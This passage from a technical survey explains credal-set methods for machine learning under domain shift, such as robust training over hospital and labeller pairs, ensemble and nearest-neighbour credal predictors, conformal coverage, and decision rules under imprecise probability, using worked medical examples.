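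They also prove that real disagreement causes some error that no learning algorithm can avoid. Suppose two radiologists agree except on 20 per cent of images, where one reports pneumonia and the other does not. Any prediction for a disputed image is wrong according to one of them. The model's error rates against the two radiologists therefore add up to at least 0.2, and the larger is at least 0.1. The upper bound adds 0.2 for the same disagreement, so in this case it is within about a factor of two of the best possible guarantee. The theorem proves that credal sets with this unavoidable error exist for any diameter, but not that every set with the same diameter has the same unavoidable error.

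Wang and Chau (September 2026) prove a bound of similar form for their two-output network. The true risk is at most the lowest achievable value of the joint training objective, plus an estimation error, an optimisation error and one further term. More data and better training can reduce the two errors, but the further term remains even with unlimited data, as the diameter does in credal learning theory.

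### Training against the worst pair

A structured credal set can also serve as the set of distributions in distributionally robust optimisation. By the argument about corners, a model's largest risk over the set occurs at one of the pairs. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore reduce training to

min over f of max over (i, j) of R(f, P_ij),

where P_ij combines environment i with labeller j. As they note, this is group DRO with groups defined by hospital and labeller. With three hospitals and four radiologists, the engineer compares twelve risks at each step. To estimate all of them she needs labels from every radiologist for images from every hospital, or a model of how each radiologist would have labelled the missing ones.

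They suggest two ways to train. The simpler one finds the pair with the highest loss and updates the model on that pair alone, which can make training jump between pairs. A smoother alternative minimises

τ × log Σ exp(R_ij / τ),

where R_ij is the estimated risk for a pair and τ is a positive number. This gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(R_ij/τ), so a small τ concentrates training on the worst pair and a large τ brings the weights close to equal.

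Venkatesh and colleagues describe the approach as free of hyperparameters because the engineer does not have to choose the radius of a ball around the data. She still chooses which environments and labellers to include, and τ if she uses the smoother objective. The diameter does not appear in the min-max problem, so measuring it does not change the trained model.

Their experiments test the theorems on simulated data. For the distance bounds, they combined 20 normal input distributions with 10 labellers, which gives 40,000 ordered comparisons. Every distance was within the bounds. When both the input distribution and the labeller changed and the labellers gave probabilities, the true distance was on average 0.24 above the lower bound and 0.17 below the upper one. For labellers with fixed thresholds, the averages were 0.23 and 0.10, but in the worst case the upper bound was 0.94 too high.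 The bounds are always valid, but for some pairs they are too loose to give much information about the distance.

The estimates of disagreement were more precise. With 1,000 inputs and five consistent labellers, the estimated diameter was off by 0.012 on average, compared with an average true value of 0.465. In most tests with consistent labellers, the theoretical margin was about twice the 95th-percentile error. The margin grew only slowly with the number of labellers, from 0.043 for two to 0.092 for a thousand. For noisy annotators with error rates of up to 0.5, the estimate averaged 0.521, above the theoretical disagreement rate of 0.500, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Venkatesh and colleagues did not train a classifier in these experiments or compare their min-max objective with other methods, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

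## Models that predict a set of probabilities under domain shift

The bounds of credal learning theory give one number for a whole hospital, but a doctor usually wants to know how far to trust the prediction for one patient. An ordinary classifier gives little help, because it outputs a single vector of class probabilities, which does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 for pneumonia may mean that half of all patients with such an X-ray have pneumonia, in which case more training data would not change the answer (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the X-ray may come from a scanner that was absent from the training data, and a slightly different model would have given 0.2 or 0.9 (epistemic uncertainty).

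A credal predictor outputs a set of class-probability vectors for each input. In X-ray classification, for example, the set is ideally small for images like those in the training data and large when an unfamiliar domain makes the class uncertain.

### From intervals to a decision

Suppose an engineer trains two networks on the same records and applies both to an X-ray from a new hospital. The figures are invented.

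| | Pneumonia | Fluid | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Lower bound | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Upper bound | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The bounds define a credal set, or "box", which contains every vector whose entries lie within the three intervals and sum to 1. Two of its four corners are the networks' predictions. Neither network predicted the other two, (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) and (0.36, 0.42, 0.22). The convex hull of the two predictions is only the line between them, and pneumonia is 0.06 more probable than fluid everywhere on it. In the box, the difference ranges from −0.06 to 0.18, so the box includes vectors in which fluid is more probable, although both networks gave pneumonia the higher probability. The bounds on single outcomes in Walley's football match lose a comparison in the same way.

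A user can turn the box into a decision in several ways. Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of predicting a class is 1 minus that class's probability.

- To get a single label, the maximin rule takes the class with the highest lower bound. This is pneumonia, at 0.36.
- To get a set of labels, the user drops every class that some other class beats throughout the box. The upper bound for "clear" is 0.34, which is below the lower bound for pneumonia, so the answer is "pneumonia or fluid". With the convex hull, it would be pneumonia alone.
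- To allow abstention, the user gives it a cost. Suppose referring the X-ray to a radiologist costs 0.6 as much as an error. Naming pneumonia costs between 0.52 and 0.64, so maximin refers the patient. The average of the two predictions gives pneumonia a probability of 0.42 and a cost of 0.58, so a user who relied on the average would not refer.

Interval dominance and maximality can differ in general, but they always keep the same labels when the set of probabilities is a box whose bounds are all attainable. For any two classes, such a box contains a vector that gives the first its lowest probability and the second its highest, so if their intervals overlap, neither class dominates the other under either rule.

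A user can also abstain on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. The usual score for a credal set is the difference between the highest and lowest Shannon entropy in it. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0 for a certain outcome and 1.10 for three equally likely ones. In the example, the highest entropy is 1.097 and the lowest is 0.947, so the score is 0.15. If the three intervals move towards certainty but keep their widths, becoming 0.76–0.88, 0–0.12 and 0–0.24, the score rises to 0.35. Löhr and colleagues mention that critics object to the measure for this reason, and they repeat some of their tests using the average interval width instead, which is 0.16 for both sets of intervals.

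### Accuracy, detection and coverage

Researchers may call a credal predictor robust for any of three reasons. Its labels may be more accurate in a new domain. Its uncertainty scores may be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, which lets the user detect the unfamiliar ones. Or its sets may contain the true class probabilities, a property called coverage. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution for the input.

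Good coverage, good detection and correct labels do not imply one another. A predictor that always outputs the set of all probability vectors has perfect coverage, but it gives every input the same score, so it detects nothing. Halving the width of every interval would not change detection by width, which depends only on how the inputs rank, but coverage could fall sharply. A network can also predict the right label with the wrong probability, for example by giving pneumonia a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.80.

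All three can fail together on Colored MNIST. Every combination of colour and shape occurs in the training domains, so no single test image is unfamiliar. For a red low digit, the probability of label 1 is 0.57 in one training domain and 0.75 in the other, but 0.04 in the test domain. A credal set from 0.57 to 0.75 would be fairly narrow, so its width would not indicate a problem, yet even its lower end would be more than 0.5 above the true value.

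### Ensembles trained for different amounts of shift

Most credal predictors for neural networks start from a deep ensemble, which is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. The credal wrapper, a method from 2025, takes the lowest and highest probability that the members give each class and forms a box from these bounds, as in the example above.

Two methods build the set of probabilities into training. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues proposed credal Bayesian deep learning, which replaces the single prior distribution of a Bayesian neural network with a set of priors. In the version that Löhr and colleagues tested, ten Bayesian networks have priors with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3, and the credal set is the convex hull of their ten average predictions. Credal deep ensembles (2024) output a lower and an upper probability for each class. Training applies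 an ordinary loss to the upper bounds and a loss on the hardest examples to the lower bounds.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that the disagreement in most of these ensembles comes mainly from random starting weights. It shows how sensitive the optimisation is, and this need not have much to do with what changes in a new hospital. Even credal deep ensembles use the same assumed amount of shift for every member. Their own method, CreDRO, varies it:

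1. The engineer chooses a number δ_G, by default 0.5, and gives each member its own δ, evenly spaced from δ_G to 1.
2. For each batch of training examples, each member computes its losses and keeps only the fraction δ with the highest losses.
3. The member's weights change so as to reduce the average loss on those examples.
4. At test time, the lowest and highest probabilities across members form a box.

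With five members and batches of 128, the members train on the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples in each batch, respectively. The average loss over the hardest fraction δ is the CVaR with λ = 1 − δ. CreDRO applies it to examples instead of domains, so it needs no domain labels. IRO also trains for a range of λ, but the operator has to pick one, whereas CreDRO keeps the predictions for all its values of λ and reports their spread.

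Wang and colleagues argue that hard examples may belong to minority groups, so concentrating on them imitates a shift. This works only if the relevant shift appears among the hard examples strongly enough to change what a member learns. On Colored MNIST, error rates suggest that it does not. The colour rule is wrong on 15 per cent of the pooled training images, or 30 per cent of the hardest half, whereas the shape rule is wrong on 50 per cent of that half. Training therefore favours colour for every member, and the members would agree with each other in the test domain.

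In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of twenty networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well the ensembles detected images from five other datasets as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

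| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| CreDRO training without credal sets | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| CreDRO | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

Four of these rows separate the effect of the training from that of the credal set. The deep ensemble averages 91.4 over the five datasets. Changing only the training raises this average to 92.5, changing only the way of scoring disagreement raises it to 92.6, and changing both raises it to 94.0. On this evidence, the two changes contribute about equally.

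Other figures in the same paper raise doubts about how much the training contributes. The twentieth member of CreDRO has δ = 1, which makes it an ordinary network, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.6 per cent, against 94.1 to 94.5 for the ordinary networks in the credal wrapper. This member trains on every example, so selecting hard ones cannot explain its gain, and something else about the training probably differed. The range of assumed shifts also seems to matter little. With five members and δ_G = 0.9, every member trains on at least 115 of the 128 examples in a batch, but the average score is 92.8, against 92.9 with δ_G = 0.5 and 91.5 for the credal wrapper. Wang and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the choice of δ_G, but it also suggests that the benefit does not come from covering a wide range of shifts.

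An independent comparison supports the same conclusion. Löhr and colleagues reimplemented CreDRO with ten members and δ_G = 0.5, and trained the credal wrapper with the same settings. Both methods scored 91.8 on CIFAR-100 and 92.0 on Places365, and on SVHN they scored 97.2 and 97.1 respectively.

The best evidence for selecting hard examples comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the training labels at random. They compared CreDRO with other methods, including a control that gives extra weight to random examples instead of hard ones. On SVHN, CreDRO scored 88.9, the control 83.8 and the credal wrapper 83.7. Mislabelled images also have high losses, which might have made CreDRO score lower than the control, but Wang and colleagues suggest that these losses are too erratic for training to select the same images consistently. On Fashion-MNIST, however, credal deep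 ensembles scored 93.3 and CreDRO 89.8.

A model used in a new hospital usually faces the same task with different images, unlike a CIFAR-10 model shown photographs of house numbers. Wang and colleagues tested this case with Camelyon17, a dataset for recognising tumours in tissue images from five Dutch medical centres. They trained on 383,406 images from three centres that use one make of scanner, and tested on 255,968 images from two centres with other makes. They then rejected the images with the widest probability intervals, which would go to a pathologist, and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should rise as more images are rejected. CreDRO had the best accuracy curve. With credal deep ensembles, accuracy fell as more images were rejected, so their intervals were misleading. The comparison did not include the credal wrapper, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the training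 or the use of intervals made the difference.

### Optimistic and worst-case losses on graphs

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. In heterophilic graphs, neighbours often belong to different classes, so repeated mixing can blur the features that distinguish them. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) therefore pass the features from every layer to the output layer.

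The output layer gives each class an interval of scores, with a midpoint and a half-length, and converts the scores to probabilities. The lower probability of a class uses its own lowest score and the highest scores of the other classes. The upper probability uses its own highest score and the lowest scores of the others. For example, take three classes with midpoints 1, 0 and 0. If all half-lengths are zero, the first class has probability 0.58. If they are all 0.5, its probability ranges from 0.33 to 0.79.

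Training minimises a pair of losses, as in credal deep ensembles:

average of −log(upper probability of the true class) over all nodes + average of −log(lower probability of the true class) over the hardest fraction δ of nodes.

The optimistic part of the objective alone would reward wide intervals, because widening them raises the upper probability of the true class. The worst-case part limits the width by penalising small lower bounds where the network does badly. The resulting width is a compromise between the two, and the objective does not tie it to a chosen level of coverage.

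Tolloso and Bacciu hid some classes during training and tested whether nodes from those classes got high uncertainty scores. The network cannot predict the true class of such a node, so the experiment tests only detection. The table gives AUROC for two scores from the credal network and for the better of two scores from an ordinary ensemble.

| Graph | Credal: entropy difference | Credal: lowest entropy | Ensemble |
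|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (Wikipedia) | 77.7 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia) | 77.0 | 73.9 | 59.1 |
| Paper citations | 63.8 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| Patent citations | 60.1 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Co-authors | 70.9 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| Reddit posts | 67.3 | 66.4 | 72.1 |

The credal network has the best result on the first four graphs, which are heterophilic, but on the citation graphs it comes first only when nodes are scored by the lowest entropy in the set, which measures how ambiguous a node is even under the most confident vector. The spread of the set, which is supposed to reflect ignorance, detects hidden classes on the citation graphs slightly less well than the ensemble does. Before deployment, a user would have no labelled examples of the hidden classes for choosing between the scores.

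### Sets that widen away from the training data

An ensemble's set of probabilities is narrow whenever its members make similar predictions, which can happen even on images unlike any they were trained on. Löhr and colleagues' predictor, CreWare, instead measures how much of the training data resembles the new input. It needs only one trained network, whose last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding.

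For a new image, CreWare finds the 200 nearest training embeddings and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The sum of the weights is the evidence e. Each class's share of the weight gives a first estimate p̂ of its probability. The method then keeps every vector p for which

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The lowest and highest probability of each class among these vectors give the intervals.

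If all the neighbours have the same label and the evidence is e, the interval for that class runs from α^(1/e) to 1. With α = 0.95, the value used for detection, the lower end is 0.995 for evidence of 10, 0.95 for evidence of 1 and 0.60 for evidence of 0.1. For evidence of 0.01, the lower end is below 0.01, so the image could belong to almost any class even though its nearest neighbours all have the same label.

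Löhr and colleagues tested whether the sets respond to gradual shift on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased and accuracy fell, CreWare's intervals widened substantially, while those of the other credal methods widened much less. The results were the same with corrupted images of blood cells.

CreWare also detected unfamiliar datasets better than CreDRO and the credal wrapper. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the gain was small. CreWare scored 93.1 on CIFAR-100, and the other two both scored 91.8. The gain was much larger with blood cells as the training set. On retinal images, CreWare scored 99.5, CreDRO 6.2 and the credal wrapper 6.7. A score of 6.2 means that CreDRO almost always gave a familiar blood cell higher uncertainty than a retinal image, so anyone using its uncertainty to find unfamiliar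 images would have flagged the wrong ones.

Löhr and colleagues qualify these results themselves, citing a 2025 position paper in which Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a label from uncertainty about where an input comes from. CreWare compares each input directly with the training data, so it is well suited to a test of whether the input resembles that data. But a blood cell photographed through a new microscope may lie far from the training embeddings and still be easy to classify. The wide set of probabilities then keeps the model from giving a correct answer.

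### Wide sets and what they cost

A predictor can always be safe by making less informative predictions. As α approaches 0, CreWare's set comes to contain every probability vector, and the cautious decision rule of Löhr and colleagues then predicts equal probabilities for all classes. In their tests on tissue images, this kept the worst losses low but gave a poor average loss.

Their simulated triage problem penalises excessive caution by assigning a cost of 8 to admitting a healthy patient to intensive care, compared with 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis. The training data contain only six examples of one unusual form of sepsis. CreWare with the cautious rule lowered the average of the worst tenth of costs from 10.2 to 6.7 compared with a model that minimises expected cost, but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to sets from the credal wrapper also reduced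 the worst costs, but by admitting nearly every patient to intensive care, at about three times the mean cost. With 30 examples of the unusual form, the difference largely disappeared, and the wrapper's worst costs were slightly lower (6.36 against 6.49).

Measuring coverage and size together answers the objection directly. Löhr and colleagues do this on CIFAR-10-H, where many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The shares of people who chose each class approximate the true class probabilities. Coverage is the fraction of images whose shares lie in the predicted set, and efficiency is 1 minus the average interval width. Predicting the set of all probability vectors gives a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0, and lowering α moves CreWare towards that point. They report that CreWare combines high coverage with good efficiency and is competitive with the other methods.

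The comparison may favour CreWare when all the annotators agree, because the "true" vector then gives one class a probability of exactly 1. The networks' softmax probabilities never reach 1, so an interval built from them fails the strict test however close it comes. CreWare's interval includes 1 whenever the neighbours are unanimous. More importantly for domain generalisation, the experiment uses the original test images, without corruption. It shows that the sets can be informative and usually right in the training domain, but it doesn't test whether their extra width on corrupted images is enough to cover the truth there.

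Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage in advance. The engineer sets aside calibration cases with known outcomes, measures how far each prediction is from the truth, and chooses a radius that covers, say, 90 per cent of these distances, with a small correction for the finite number of cases. A ball of that radius around each new prediction then contains the truth with probability at least 0.9. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) applies this method to credal sets. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a more suitable measure gives smaller sets. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) also uses conformal methods to derive credal sets from data. The true class probabilities are hard to obtain, because a single label does not determine them. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) instead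 calibrates a small model's sets against a large model's output on unlabelled data, and so treats the large model as the standard.

The guarantee requires calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new hospital breaks this condition. Suppose prediction errors at the old hospitals are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so a radius of 0.18 covers 90 per cent of cases. If errors at the new hospital are twice as large, the same radius covers only 45 per cent. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower bounds on coverage for a limited kind of shift and recovers some of the lost coverage by recalibrating on unlabelled data from the new domain. Recalibrating makes the prediction sets larger, and it requires data that a learner in domain generalisation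 does not have.

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) makes the sets depend on distance from the training data. Its method predicts numerical values, such as house prices, and outputs a probability box, which is a lower and an upper curve for the probability that the value is below any given threshold. For example, the probability that a house costs less than 200,000 dollars might lie between 0.3 and 0.6. On the Boston housing data, the boxes were broader for inputs outside the training range than inside it, and coverage remained valid. On wine data, coverage also remained valid when the inputs were grouped by distance. Grouping matters because a method can reach 90 per cent coverage overall by covering nearly all familiar inputs and few distant ones.

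Distance can help only when a shift changes the inputs. In Colored MNIST, the test images are as close to the training data as the training images are to each other, so a method that widens its sets with distance does not widen them there. A set that covered the test domain's probability of 0.04 for a red low digit would need other information, such as more varied training domains or an assumption about how far the meaning of colour can change.

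## Whether a credal set differs from worst-case training or a distribution over domains

Minimising the largest expected loss over a credal set is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), so if the set has no other use, a sceptic can say that imprecise probability merely renames DRO. A Bayesian can object that the set is unnecessary because a probability distribution over domains already describes uncertainty about the next domain, such as a new hospital.

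### One minimisation with two names

DRO minimises the largest risk over a set of distributions. If that set is a credal set, the largest risk is the upper expectation of the loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out that DRO and imprecise probability then pose the same optimisation problem. For example, group DRO over three hospitals minimises the upper expectation over the convex hull of their distributions, because the largest risk over the hull occurs at a corner, as argued earlier.

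The equivalence is still useful, because it lets researchers compare sets that the two fields had usually studied separately. Chen and colleagues describe three sets around a distribution P, each with a tolerance ε:

- Contamination: all mixtures (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution. The worst-case risk is (1 − ε) × the average loss + ε × the largest loss.
- Trimming: every Q that could remain after someone deletes a fraction ε of P, so that P = (1 − ε)Q + εR for some R. The worst-case risk is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) with λ = ε.
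- Total variation ball: every Q within distance ε of P. The worst-case risk is (1 − ε) × CVaR + ε × the largest loss.

Contamination can make the worst-case risk infinite if the loss has no upper limit, so Chen and colleagues confine the contamination to a bounded region that they estimate from data. Error rates don't have this problem because they cannot exceed 1. Those of models f and g in the three hospitals are (0.10, 0.12, 0.40) and (0.20, 0.22, 0.24). In the table, P is the equal mixture of the hospitals, the contaminating distribution must be a mixture of them, and ε is 1/3.

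| Set | Weights that are worst for f | Worst risk of f | Worst risk of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.222, 0.222, 0.556 | 0.271 | 0.227 |
| Trimming | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.230 |
| Total variation ball | 0, 0.333, 0.667 | 0.307 | 0.233 |

Model g has the lower worst-case risk in each row, but only once the tolerance ε exceeds 0.077 for contamination, 0.133 for trimming and 0.051 for the ball. An engineer who reuses a value of ε with a different set can't expect the same degree of caution.

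Trimming also explains the cap on the domain weights behind CVaR. With λ = 1/3, the definition requires

1/3 = (2/3)wᵢ + (1/3)rᵢ

for each hospital i, where wᵢ is its weight in Q and rᵢ its weight in the deleted part R. So rᵢ = 1 − 2wᵢ, which is negative if wᵢ exceeds 1/2. Conversely, if no wᵢ exceeds 1/2, all the rᵢ are at least 0, and they sum to 3 − 2 = 1, so R is a proper mixture. The credal set for λ = 1/3 therefore contains exactly the weightings in which no hospital gets more than half. It is a triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The worst case lies at a corner, so the CVaR is the average over the two hospitals where the model does worst.

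### Risk aversion and ignorance

CVaR belongs to a family that finance calls coherent risk measures. Applied to risk profiles, such a measure satisfies four conditions:

- doubling every domain risk doubles the measure;
- the measure of a sum of two profiles is at most the sum of their measures;
- adding a constant to every domain risk adds that constant to the measure;
- raising domain risks never lowers the measure.

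*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) builds on a theorem that these measures coincide with Walley's coherent upper expectations when losses are bounded. Every rule that meets the four conditions therefore takes the largest weighted average loss over some fixed set of domain weights.

Some domain generalisation methods do not meet these conditions. Quantile risk minimisation at α = 0.6 breaks the second, because it gives the profiles (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) a value of 0 each but gives their sum, (0, 1, 1), a value of 1. V-REx breaks the fourth, because a large variance penalty makes the profile (0.20, 0.20) preferable to (0.10, 0.20). The objection that a credal set only renames an existing objective therefore applies to group DRO and CVaR, but not to quantile risk minimisation or V-REx, which no set of domain weights can reproduce.

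Fröhlich and Williamson favour a narrower class, spectral risk measures, which includes CVaR. With three equally weighted domains, such a measure sorts the risks from lowest to highest and applies fixed weights that never decrease. The weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give f a value of 0.256. No single λ produces these weights, but a blend of 60 per cent average risk, 20 per cent CVaR at λ = 1/3 and 20 per cent worst-case risk does. An operator who can set only λ therefore controls one parameter in a family that has two. Fröhlich and Williamson also examine rules for combining two risk measures. They conclude that the legitimate rules are about as varied as the measures themselves, so the operator can't settle the choice by mathematics alone.

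The same formula can also describe different states of mind. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are at least partly unknown. Fröhlich and Williamson call it "hallucinated ambiguity" when an engineer facing a problem of risk deliberately introduces a set of distributions. At λ = 1/3, CVaR suits a doctor who thinks her hospital is equally likely to resemble each of the three and who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It also suits a doctor who cares only about expected error but knows only that none of the three has a probability above 1/2.

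The two doctors respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both learn that the probabilities are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.35. The second doctor no longer needs a credal set and picks f, whose expected error is 0.212, compared with 0.221 for g. The first doctor is as averse to risk as before, and her CVaR is now 0.267 for f and 0.231 for g, so she still picks g. The evidence gives the second doctor a reason to change λ, which someone who treats λ purely as a preference would miss.

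### Other ways to choose from the same set

DRO returns a model, while a credal set also shows which comparisons between models the evidence does not settle. For λ = 1/3, the risk of f minus the risk of g is −0.10 + 0.26w₃, which ranges from −0.10 to 0.03, so neither model is better throughout the set. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) distinguishes this from a tie by considering a small improvement to one option, which would break a tie but can leave incomparable options incomparable. Lowering f's error rate by 0.01 in every hospital still leaves f and g unranked. At λ = 2/15, their CVaRs are equal, so the same improvement would make DRO choose f.

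Minimax regret is a rule that can disagree with DRO about f and g. The regret of a model under a given distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available model has there. The rule chooses the model whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. Regret is largest at a corner, so three rows are enough for λ = 1/3:

| Weights | Risk of f | Risk of g | Regret of f | Regret of g |
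|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |

DRO selects g because its largest risk is 0.23, compared with 0.26 for f. Minimax regret selects f because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.10 for g. Maximality and E-admissibility keep both. As λ rises, DRO switches from f to g at λ = 0.13, and minimax regret does so at λ = 0.57.

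Minimax regret has an awkward property: adding a model that the engineer would not use can change her choice between the other two. With a third model whose risks are (0.30, 0.30, 0), the largest regrets become 0.11 for f, 0.10 for g and 0.19 for the third model, so the rule now selects g instead of f.

An example in Troffaes (2007), *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, illustrates a different weakness of DRO. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and someone must choose one of six bets. One bet always pays 2.35. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its lowest expected value is 2.28. Maximin selects the constant bet, which is not E-admissible because at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected value. A person who can randomise would also reject it, because taking the 3-or-2 bet with probability 0.8, and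 a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads with probability 0.2, gives an expected 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Randomising also explains the difference between maximality and E-admissibility. In the earlier comparison, maximality did not rule out model h, with risks (0.17, 0.19, 0.33), although h was not the best model under any weights. Choosing between f and g by a coin toss for each patient gives error rates of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.32, lower than h's in every hospital. Troffaes shows that the two rules agree once all such mixtures are available.

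Troffaes also compares how much computation the rules need. For n options, interval dominance needs 2n bounds on expectations, maximality needs n² − n, and E-admissibility needs n linear programs. For 1,000 models, that means 2,000 bounds, 999,000 bounds and 1,000 linear programs. He suggests using interval dominance first to shorten the list. This is practical for a catalogue of trained models, but not for the possible settings of a neural network, because there are infinitely many.

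Imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) keeps only part of the partial order. It trains for the best CVaR at each λ, so it omits models such as the earlier model k, which suits hospitals like hospital 2. But a credal predictor can show the user its whole set and let her decide whether "pneumonia or fluid" is a good enough answer.

Someone who leaves options unranked can miss a certain gain when choices come in sequence. The encyclopedia discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone who knows nothing about a coin is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing it seems permissible. But refusing both gives up a certain gain of 5. A person with a single probability for heads would always accept at least one of the bets. Some decision rules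 for credal sets also forbid refusing both, though philosophers have found that these rules have odd consequences in other cases.

### Why a uniform prior may not express ignorance

A Bayesian engineer assigns probabilities to the possible distributions of the next hospital and minimises expected risk. If she thinks the next hospital is equally likely to have the distribution of hospital 1, 2 or 3, she chooses f, which has an expected risk of 0.207, compared with 0.220 for the alternative.

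Singh and colleagues report Walley's objection, in section 5.5 of his 1991 book, that no single distribution can represent ignorance. An engineer who has sold software to hundreds of hospitals, a third of each type, has good reason to assign equal probabilities. An engineer who has no idea where her software will go has no such reason, yet both would hold the same distribution and choose f with the same confidence. A credal set distinguishes them, because the first engineer's set would be a small region around equal probabilities and the second's would be the whole triangle.

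"Uniform" is also ambiguous. Suppose the next hospital's patients are a blend of the three types in unknown proportions. We could represent our ignorance of the blend with a uniform distribution over all blends or with one over hospital 3's share alone. The first gives hospital 3 an average share of 1/3, which makes f better. The second gives it an average share of 1/2, which makes g better by 0.03.

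Some Bayesians reply that suspending judgement means adopting the most even distribution compatible with the evidence, and that the choice of variables already encodes some evidence. For the blend, they would need a reason to choose between thinking in terms of three shares and thinking in terms of one. Their reply is more convincing when the prior comes from data, such as records from hundreds of hospitals.

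Credal sets that represent complete ignorance also have a problem that the encyclopedia calls belief inertia. Suppose the next hospital is exactly like one of the three, and the credal set contains every possible assignment of probabilities to them. One member assigns probability 1 to hospital 1, and no number of mistakes by f can lower that probability. Even after f misclassifies 8 of the first 20 patients, the updated set is still the whole triangle, and f and g are still unranked. By then, the Bayesian with equal prior probabilities would be almost certain that the next hospital is like hospital 3.

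Walley accepts that nothing can be learned from a starting point of complete ignorance, and recommends sets that are only nearly ignorant. If every member gives each hospital a prior probability of at least 0.05, then after those 20 patients every member gives hospital 3 a probability of at least 0.89, and g is now the better choice under every member. Someone has to choose the 0.05 bound.

### How a second-order distribution collapses

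Section 5.10 of Walley's book concerns second-order distributions, which are probability distributions over probability distributions. Singh and colleagues summarise Walley as arguing that, if the distributions imply dispositions to act, a coherent person who holds a second-order distribution must end up with a credal set of one member.

A ticket that pays 1 euro if f misdiagnoses the next patient shows why. It is worth 0.10 euros if the patient is at a hospital like hospital 1, 0.12 if like hospital 2, and 0.40 if like hospital 3. Someone who considers these equally likely values the ticket at 0.207 euros, whether she is buying or selling. The same calculation gives a single price for every other bet on the patient. These prices are expectations under the average distribution

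P̄ = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃)/3.

Imprecision consists of a gap between buying and selling prices, and her second-order distribution leaves no gap. Someone certain that the next hospital is an equal blend of the three would quote the same prices.

The argument is valid for one patient and a loss that counts errors. Hierarchical Bayesians, who model uncertainty at several levels, can reply that the upper level matters once there is a second patient. If f misdiagnoses the first, the probability that the hospital is like hospital 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.65, and f's expected error on the next patient rises from 0.207 to 0.297. That makes g the better choice, with an expected error of 0.230. Someone who is certain of the blend would learn nothing from the mistake and keep f. But learning from mistakes requires feedback from the new hospital, which the engineer does not have before deployment.

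The upper level can also affect the first choice if harm is not proportional to the number of errors. Suppose an error rate above 0.30 at a hospital leads to a lawsuit that costs as much as a further 0.10 increase in the rate. Under equal probabilities, f has a one in three chance of a lawsuit, so its expected loss is 0.207 + 0.033 = 0.240. The expected loss of g stays at 0.220, so g is the better choice. This is ordinary Bayesian decision theory, and it protects against a bad hospital without a credal set, but it requires the engineer to know the cost of a lawsuit and the probability of each kind of hospital.

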